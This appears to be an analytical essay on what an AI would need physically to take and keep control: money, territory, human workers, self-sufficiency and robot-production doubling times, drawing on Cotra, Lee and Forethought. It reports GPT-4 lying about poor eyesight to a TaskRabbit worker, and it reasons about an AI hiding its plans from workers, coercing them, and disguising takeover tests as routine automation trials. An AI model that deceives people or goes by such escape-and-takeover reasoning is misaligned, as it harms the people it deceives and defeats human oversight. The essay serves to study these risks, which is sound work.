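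Claude lost money running a vending machine at Anthropic's office. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to staff who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models. But when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded the AI running it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

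These models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the losses are poor evidence of what AI can do now. The hiring is more useful evidence. Claude could easily arrange restocking because Andon Labs had agreed to it in advance and everyone knew who was in charge. An AI working in secret would have to find strangers and give them a reason for the job.

An early case suggests that AI systems may have little difficulty buying small favours from people. While testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, researchers had it message a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. He accepted this weak excuse and helped for a few dollars. The researchers had suggested the site and carried out some of the steps, so GPT-4 hardly hired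 him on its own.

Money alone is enough to pay people for many errands, but someone who wires a building or guards a warehouse needs a fuller explanation, because they come every day, see what the place is for and talk about it at home. Keeping a large workforce for years therefore requires a respectable employer or a convincing cover story.

### The Binance theft

In the largest recent example of what digital access can yield, human hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

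The theft took a lot of human preparation. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that the group usually gets in by posing as recruiters. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of work, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps didn't need AI.

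An AI could probably do much of the preparation for such a theft. Writing to engineers for months is repetitive and takes patience, and people already struggle to tell AI from humans by text. But nobody has documented an AI carrying out a theft like this by itself, and TraderTraitor had experience from earlier hacks.

After stealing the tokens, the thieves still had to find people who would exchange them for ordinary money. They spent days swapping the tokens, mostly into the cryptocurrency ether, in thousands of apparently automated transactions. The FBI published a list of their addresses and urged exchanges and other companies to block transactions from those addresses. Binance told customers it had replaced about 95 percent of the loss with its own money, and it began reopening withdrawals within three days.

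### What the money can buy

Stolen money is most useful for buying things that arrive quickly and draw few questions, such as rented computing or a week of a freelancer's time, and much less useful for building a factory. Suppose investigators have a 10 percent chance each month of tracing the money and seizing whatever it bought. A purchase that is used up within a month would escape seizure 90 percent of the time. A plant that takes two years to build would be completed only about 8 percent of the time, and it would then remain at an address known to its electricity supplier.

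Sellers are another obstacle. Anyone can rent a few servers, but few companies sell advanced chips by the thousand, and those companies want to know who is buying. An AI could work through a front company with human directors, as criminals do, but the directors would know something was odd, and they could be arrested or steal the money.

Legitimate money doesn't have these problems, and there is far more of it. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into Agent-5's economic zones, hundreds of times what the Binance thieves took, and the police aren't trying to recover it. An AI that people trust therefore has much less reason to steal. Theft and freelancing matter mainly to an AI that people don't trust, or one that needs a little money its owners don't know about.

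### Territory and the off switch

North Korea can turn stolen cryptocurrency into military power because it already has a country. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies regard such thefts as a major source of funds for its weapons programmes. The FBI can publish cryptocurrency addresses, but it can't send officers to Pyongyang. An AI with the same $6.3 billion would have nowhere comparable to spend it. Any warehouse it rented would be in some government's territory, and a few police officers could close it.

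AI systems can already take some of the early steps toward control, at least on a small scale. They can break into unmonitored networks, do a growing share of paid computer work, and hire people for short jobs. Nothing in the 2026 record comes close to holding territory against people trying to retake it.

These systems have also shown nothing close to an ability to survive disconnection. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company could have ended the intrusion by stopping the test. A model that copied itself to hijacked computers would be harder to stop, though, as Lifland points out, it would be short of chips and easy to notice. Even unnoticed, it would rely on the computers' owners to pay for electricity and replace broken parts.

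## How many people an AI population would need to keep running

An AI that controlled every computer in the world would still depend on the people who run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

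### What the AIs would have to run

To survive, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power grid, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient to fit more copies onto the same chips. After that, according to Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they might need mines for very pure quartz, factories that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, and new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own factories and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

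Each of these has its own suppliers. A quartz mine needs trucks, the trucks need tyres, and somebody has to make the machines that make the tyres. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the idea with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Clara Collier, the moderator, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

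AIs could have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient, because somebody would first have to put them in charge of the machines. If people were still building and maintaining the power stations when they all died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that the gap between having the skills and using them would last more than a couple of years. AI companies automate their own work as fast as they can, and they could take over the work of any supplier that lagged. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption mainly concerns more cautious organisations.

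AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. They wouldn't need to be self-sufficient to take control, though, and Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did important physical work for them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She had told Rob Wiblin (2026) about one way this could happen, in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*. She expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task by the early 2030s. Those AIs would use human labour to build robots for themselves, and within another year or two they could run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without people.

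Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10 percent. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. Once somebody builds a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

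Starship's delivery robots are a good reason to be cautious about machines that work well in a demonstration. They are weaker evidence of how fast AI companies would automate their own supply chain, because a chip shortage costs those companies billions, while a robot that delivers lunch saves a few dollars.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra said factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. She thinks the main reason is their software. If so, better AI would make many existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware also falls well short of the human body, especially in its hands and its durability.

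Tests from autumn 2026 support Cotra's view of the software. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September, briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. Earlier language models had mostly sent instructions such as "pick up a rag" to a separate program that moved the arm, but Astra set the gripper's exact positions itself. However, it had to pause for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most jobs. A robot also couldn't carry the computers that Astra runs on, so it would probably need a smaller onboard model for when it lost its connection.

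GPT-6 Astra's successor did much better on real robots. The robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks thirty times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. The test uses the same kind of robot throughout, so most of the gain presumably came from the model.

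Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in three months.

The skills are still very uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on steering a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could reliably walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got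 only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. Much repair work is more like loading a dishwasher than walking, because it involves reaching into awkward spaces and handling parts of many shapes.

Factories have so far tried humanoids on simpler jobs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Carolina Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind robot-control model that the company had tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers, with a 96 percent success rate. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial ran, how many attempts the robot made or how fast it had to work, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reported that in the company's other tests, the success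 rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

A 4 percent failure rate leaves a lot of work for people. Suppose a robot like Apollo 2 handled 120 parts an hour, and a person needed two minutes to fix each failure. The robot would fail about five times an hour, so one person could look after about six robots. At 99.9 percent reliability, the same person could look after 250. Either failure rate would save a factory a lot of money, but the factory would still need someone on site.

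### Hands, touch and wear

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training their robots on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

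Brooks thinks machine learning worked so well for speech and images partly because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit them in a form people could still understand. Nobody has done this for touch, yet companies such as Tesla and Figure were training humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Brooks also points out that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That March, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists that useful humanoids were only a few years away. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

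Brooks accepts that robots can handle cloth without a sense of touch, since they can see how they are holding it, so XDOF's T-shirt is weak evidence against him. A better reason to doubt his timetable is that, according to Playground, performance on precision tasks improved sharply in the autumn after a year without measurable progress.

An AI population might also manage without human-like hands. The woman with numb fingertips lit her match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. A business might not accept a worker who takes four times as long, but AIs that only needed to keep a power station running could use four robots instead. They could also change the work to suit the robots. Brooks describes how companies that post parcels adopted soft packaging as warehouses adopted suction cups, because the two work well together. Lee said that cheap,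 reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs.

Lee worries more about wear. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If robots had to fill 100,000 posts around the clock and each lasted five years, the AIs would have to replace 20,000 a year. If each lasted only a week, they would have to replace or rebuild 5.2 million a year, and the repair shops would need robots too. None of the autumn's tests measured how long a robot lasts. Cotra said she would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and it clearly has not. Lee is watching how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair, so better scores on control tests would probably change his view less.

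### What the workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of what those workers know is tacit knowledge, meaning practical knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that one machine needs unusual settings to prevent a certain fault.

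Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects AIs to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee's example probably overstates the problem, because it assumes that all the knowledge disappears overnight. An AI that had watched the technicians for years and logged every setting they used would start with far more knowledge than a textbook contains. But trial and error is expensive in a chip plant, because a mistake can ruin a batch of wafers and may not show up until much later.

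Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how much anyone would gain from automating these plants. Lee assumed the plants had already automated most routine tasks and mainly needed people when a machine broke down. Replacing those people would save their salaries, but might not make the plants much faster. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand from AI. With fewer specialists to train, companies could build new plants more quickly, including in countries that lack experienced staff.

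The incentive to train AI for specific jobs is weaker further back in the supply chain. Nobody has much reason to train an AI on the quirks of a small valve factory, yet a chip plant might have to stop if it can't get a valve. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. She expects AI to learn many physical skills at around the same time from one very broad body of training, much as language models learned to write essays, code and hold conversations.

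Neither of them had figures for how automated chip plants and power stations already are. Cotra wants somebody to map everything that goes into producing AI, including how many people, machines and power stations it takes, and to track how the number of people changes. Nobody appears to have published such a map. A useful one would also record how long each site could run unattended. A quartz mine can stand idle for months if enough quartz is stored, but a power grid needs constant attention.

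### Somebody at every site

Lee expects automation to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs. The work left to people would be spread all over the world, because somebody has to climb the telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck.

Suppose an AI population depends on 100,000 sites, each with 20 people on duty at all hours. A full-time worker covers about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so after holidays and illness it takes about five people to fill each post. The sites would therefore employ 10 million people. If robots took over 99 percent of the work and people could do the rest from one place, 100,000 people would be enough. But if the remaining work came up without warning at every site, each site would need someone there at all hours. That would take 500,000 people, who would spend most of their working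 hours waiting.

The AIs could reduce this number in several ways. Suppose 40,000 of the sites are data centres and parts of the power system, and the other 60,000 are mines, factories and depots that supply them.

- Remote operation: if AIs could deal with most problems at three-quarters of the sites by steering robots from a distance, one travelling technician might cover ten of those sites.
- Stockpiles: with enough spare chips and parts, the AIs could close all 60,000 suppliers until the stock ran out.
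- A smaller AI population: a tenth as many AIs might need only a tenth of the power and data-centre sites.

| Change | Posts to fill at all hours | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Remote operation | 32,500 | 162,500 |
| Stockpiles | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| A smaller AI population | 64,000 | 320,000 |
| All three | 1,300 | 6,500 |

Shrinking the AI population barely reduces the number of people needed, because making even a few chips takes the same kinds of mines and factories. Combining a smaller population with stockpiles reduces the number a great deal, partly because the chips that the larger population no longer uses become spares. But the 6,500 people would keep the AIs running only until the spares ran out, and the AI population could hardly grow in the meantime, so it would be far from self-sufficient. The figures also leave out the people who feed, house and treat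 the workers, and including them could easily double the totals.

### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which about a thousand unskilled people sustain an AI population. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and the people would do the rest. They would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could see what they were doing and tell them what to do next. This is AI-directed labour, physical work done by people who follow an AI's detailed instructions. Agent-5 directs its builders in much the same way in *AI 2027*.

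Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, though he wasn't sure of the figure. If a thousand bodies were enough, he pointed out, the AI could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep replacing them. A thousand such robots would need about 52,000 replacements or repairs a year.

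Instructions from an AI through an earpiece would help most with jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do. They would help less when a worker has to judge by feel how far to tighten a fitting, because the AI can't feel the fitting and the worker doesn't know what it should feel like.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep running, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks takeover risk depends heavily on whether that number falls to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit enough people to keep itself running against everyone else's wishes.

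Secrecy is also much easier with fewer workers. Suppose each worker had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of finding out what the AI was planning and convincing the authorities. With 500,000 workers, the AI could expect about 50 of them to do so each year. With 6,500, it would have about an even chance of getting through a year without anyone doing so, and with 1,000, about a 90 percent chance.

The number of people an AI needs matters much less while people trust it. Tens of millions of people already keep AI running without being coerced. They are paid to mine quartz or repair power lines, and may never think about what the electricity is for. They would probably keep working under a misaligned AI that had quietly gained control of their governments. Their numbers become an obstacle if they learn what they are supporting, since 10 million people can strike and an AI would struggle to replace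 or guard them all.

It may also be hard to know when AI has stopped needing people. Planned Obsolescence predicts a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. An AI planning a takeover would have the same doubts. It could test some of them by leaving individual sites unstaffed for a few months, which would look like an ordinary trial of automation. Testing whether the whole supply chain could keep running without people would be much harder.

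### Machines the size of bacteria

Cotra allows that AI might become self-sufficient without building millions of robots. In the debate with Lee, she imagined superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In her newsletter, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

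Bacteria already copy themselves that quickly without factories, so the laws of physics allow something of the kind. But nobody has built a machine of that size that can copy itself and do industrial work, let alone run an AI. A bacterium can't replace a power cable, so microscopic machines would make human workers unnecessary only if they could build larger machines, or if the AIs could run on them instead of on chips and no longer needed the cables.

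People who worry about AI takeover disagree about how soon such technology might arrive. Cotra told Wiblin that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* represents one extreme, in which a superintelligence appears rather suddenly and can invent nanotechnology almost immediately. Others expect equally advanced machines eventually, but only after several intermediate stages. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify giving the fast route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best scientists could discover radically new technology.

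Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem with flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. They also can't make a robot finger that heals after a cut. These examples show how far human engineers still have to go, but they don't establish how fast a superintelligence would get there. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for some experiments, since, as Amodei points out, cells grow at their own pace.

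This route would need far fewer people than a supply chain with 100,000 sites. A handful of laboratories might employ a few hundred people, who could believe they were working on a new medicine. Until the machines worked, the AIs would still depend on power stations, data centres and the people who keep them running.

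## How fast robots and factories could be built

If microscopic machines don't arrive, AIs will need millions of robots, and factories to build them, before they can do without people. Even if robots could do every job, building enough of them would take time, and how much depends mainly on how quickly their number doubles. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and that the number in use worldwide rose by 9 percent to 5 million. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. In *AI 2027*, a robot economy doubles in about a year.

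### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. They expect it to start later and run more slowly than the similar loop in AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

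Growth would begin with AI-directed labour, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Good instructions might double the average worker's productivity, and better planning might triple the average firm's. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10.

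A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate, because the gains overlap. A top firm does well partly because it has good workers and good machines, and advice alone won't give every firm good machines. Twice as many builders would also need more cranes. Even a tenfold gain would happen only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Further growth would need robots to replace the workers. A network of factories could make all the parts for more factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Each doubling of the robots would then double the workforce that builds them. Davidson and Hadshar think each doubling would take about a year at first.

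Eventually the machines might become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria can double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer fruit flies as a guide, since machines that had to rebuild a whole economy might need something like a brain. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and they conclude that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. But fruit flies live on food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling time leaves out much of the work needed to produce them.

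### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from what factories already produce. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make the doubling two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less.

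This calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that serve the factories. If there is a dollar's worth of these for every dollar's worth of factory, and the factories have to build both, doubling everything would take just over four years, or one to two years with the help of AI.

The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, could do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years, because the robots would need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in weeks. They then roughly halve that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

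They give this second method less weight, and wages are a poor guide here. Labour is expensive because it is scarce, so if there were already a billion robots, one more would be worth much less than $240,000 a year. An appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* gives a looser estimate of a few years, and notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

The doubling time should shrink as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, from the way costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. They extend this trend to 100 trillion robots, the number they think 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By then the doubling time is a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the most aggressive.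 The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend such trends too far. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots, which would slow the growth in robot numbers.

### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's work, so its one-year doubling time isn't independent evidence. In the story, a superintelligence converts existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories. By the end of 2028, the economic zones are making a million robots a month. The zones double in less than a year because they can also buy from the human economy.

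One comparison Kokotajlo and colleagues use to support this is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory mostly assembles parts that other companies make, and it can't use cars to build another factory. It also relies on steelworks, chip plants, mines and power stations. If the share of these that serves one factory weighed four times as much as the factory, copying the whole system would take about five years at the same rate of output.

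Wartime conversion is evidence of how fast a determined government can redirect an economy. In the Second World War, car makers switched to making tanks and planes with the workers, buildings and suppliers they already had. This is a precedent for converting existing plants, but not for the growth that is supposed to follow, in which robots build more factories.

The last comparison is with plants and insects, whose populations can double in weeks. But building a robot takes parts from hundreds of factories, whereas an insect needs only food to reproduce.

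In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years. An economy that now doubles every twenty years would then double about every eight months, which is still slower than insect populations grow.

### Seven and a half doublings

Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported that the market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. The third-quarter rate comes to about 64,000 a year. Reaching a million a month would require about 190 times that rate, or seven and a half doublings, which would take seven and a half years at one doubling a year. To do it in two years, roughly the time left before the end of 2028, manufacturers would have to double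 their output about every three months.

Other counts differ, but not by enough to matter much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures of 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000 for the first half of the year, and the last covers only Chinese companies. The highest figure is about 1.6 times the lowest, which is less than one doubling.

What counts as a robot matters more. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly robot vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. That is about four million machines a month, though few could help build a factory. Industrial robots could, but 12 million a year is about 20 times the number installed in 2025, or a little over four doublings. The zones in *AI 2027* make a variety of robots, so they might not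 need 12 million humanoids.

According to Denain and Rivière, humanoid production has recently doubled about every six months. At that pace it would reach 12 million a year in just under four years. But they doubt the pace will last, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Market forecasters also expect a slowdown. TechNode (2026) reported a forecast of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which means doubling about every 16 months. The research firm Omdia, cited by Fortune (2026), says shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

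Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast production grew when a war suddenly raised demand. The table converts their growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth in output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65-fold | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47-fold | 5.6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
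| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

Going from 64,000 robots a year to 12 million in two years would take nearly fourteenfold growth each year, far faster than in any of these cases. But none of them had a superintelligence in charge. In the online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Todd, participants guessed, without much evidence, that superintelligence might make a build-up about five times faster. Speeding up the American tank build-up that much would mean doubling every five weeks, which is more than fast enough for *AI 2027*.

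Growing experience would speed up production less than it might seem. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, seven and a half doublings take about five years. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, they take only two years, but by the end the number of robots would have to double every three days, which is less time than concrete takes to harden fully.

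### Tesla's converted car line

The world already has plenty of suitable factory space. Todd estimated that converted car factories could make a billion humanoids a year within five years, or about eleven for every car the world now makes. Denain and Rivière expect roughly one humanoid for every car, based on floor space. Making a million robots a month would require converting about 1 percent of the car industry by Todd's estimate and about 15 percent by theirs.

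Tesla is testing this at its factory in Fremont, California, where it plans to make a humanoid robot called Optimus. The old line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Electrek, and Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in the same space, which is close to Todd's ratio. But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that each Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so a million robots would have about 10 billion. That is about three times as many parts as in 100,000 cars, at the usual count of 30,000 per car.

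Tesla has moved quickly to replace its Model S and Model X line at Fremont with one for humanoid robots. The last cars came off the line on 9 May 2026 (EVXL, *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont*, 2026), and Tesla took the line apart in 46 days (Noqta, *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days*, 2026). By late October it had installed most of the new line and started early production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said full output would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). In December, his target for large-scale production was the final quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026), but his production dates have often slipped.

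Tesla cleared and mostly refitted the space in less than six months, but expects to take at least another year to reach full output. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was making several hundred robots a week in August, perhaps 2 percent of its eventual target of 20,000. The hands were fragile, parts didn't line up during assembly, and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at high volume. Musk said that output would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain.

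A superintelligence might avoid some of this. If it got the robot's hand right in simulation, it wouldn't have to redesign the hand while the production line was running. But it would still need suppliers with enough machines to cut the gears accurately, and it couldn't order parts in bulk until it had tested the design on real robots.

### Which delays planning could remove

Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much of the usual building time is unavoidable. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Concrete hardens at the same speed in both places, so well over half of the Western building time must come from permits, contracts, shortages of skilled workers and the way people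 organise the work. A superintelligence with a willing government might remove most of that extra time.

| Source of delay | What better planning could do |
|---|---|
| Factory layout | Remove almost all of it |
| Permits | Remove it if the government is willing |
| Training | Remove most of it by training workers during construction or guiding them live |
| Curing concrete | Shorten it with faster-setting mixes or ready-made sections |
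| Shipping | Shorten it by using nearby suppliers or air freight |
| Mining | Shorten it by expanding existing mines before opening new ones |
| Testing | Shorten it with simulations and harsher trials, though some faults appear only after months of use |
| Parts that need other parts | Shorten it by ordering early and taking machines from other industries |

The last of these is probably the hardest to avoid. A new gear plant needs grinding machines, which need precise bearings and spindles. If each of the three industries takes four months to expand and has to wait for the one before it, the gears arrive after a year, no matter how good the plan is. A planner could save time by taking grinding machines from companies that make something else, but only until those machines ran out.

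The supply of gears limits how many humanoids can be built. Each joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of two types of reducer would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 12 million a year would take 24 times that output. They think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chipmaking does.

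Chip plants take much longer to build. TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and didn't reach volume production there until late 2024. S&P Global reports that Musk plans a chip complex called Terafab, partly for Optimus, because he expects current world production to meet only a small part of his companies' needs. An AI could avoid the wait by putting chips meant for data centres into robots, but then it could run fewer copies of itself.

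Electricity involves both kinds of delay. A participant in a discussion on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, pointed out that a data centre with its own power station avoids the wait for a grid connection but still needs permits, turbines and transformers. A willing government could issue the permits in a day, but it couldn't get a large transformer that quickly, since buyers have recently often had to wait two years or more. If each robot used 500 watts around the clock, a year's output of 12 million would need 6 gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce, and the factories and mines would need more.

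Raw materials would become a problem later. A participant in the discussion of Todd's essay suggested that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. On that estimate, 12 million robots would need about 12 percent of current production, enough to raise prices but probably not to stop the build-up.

### Supply chains and weak demand

Sceptics think these delays will add up to decades. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee gave the example of Waymo, which has working self-driving technology but still needs years to build enough cars and get approval to run them. A long supply chain also has many suppliers who could each delay production. If a robot needed 1,000 different parts, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time in a given week, they would all arrive on time in only 37 percent of weeks. Stockpiles would help, but somebody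 would have to make the extra parts first.

Repairs also use up some production. A commenter on Todd's essay describes flights to Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory equipment, and calculates that a car running as many hours as a working robot would cover about a million miles in three years. But when production grows quickly, a smaller share of it goes to replacing worn-out robots. If output doubles every year, only one new robot in eight is a replacement when robots last three years, compared with about seven in ten when they last six months.

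The usual reply is that robot production grows slowly today because few people want the robots, and suppliers won't build gear plants for customers who may never appear. Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent, but these categories may overlap, since a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

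This reply explains why factories have added robots so slowly, so the eight-year doubling time is a poor guide to what is possible. It applies less well to Tesla, which wants far more robots than it can make. It also doesn't explain why wartime production didn't grow faster, since governments would have bought every tank factories could build.

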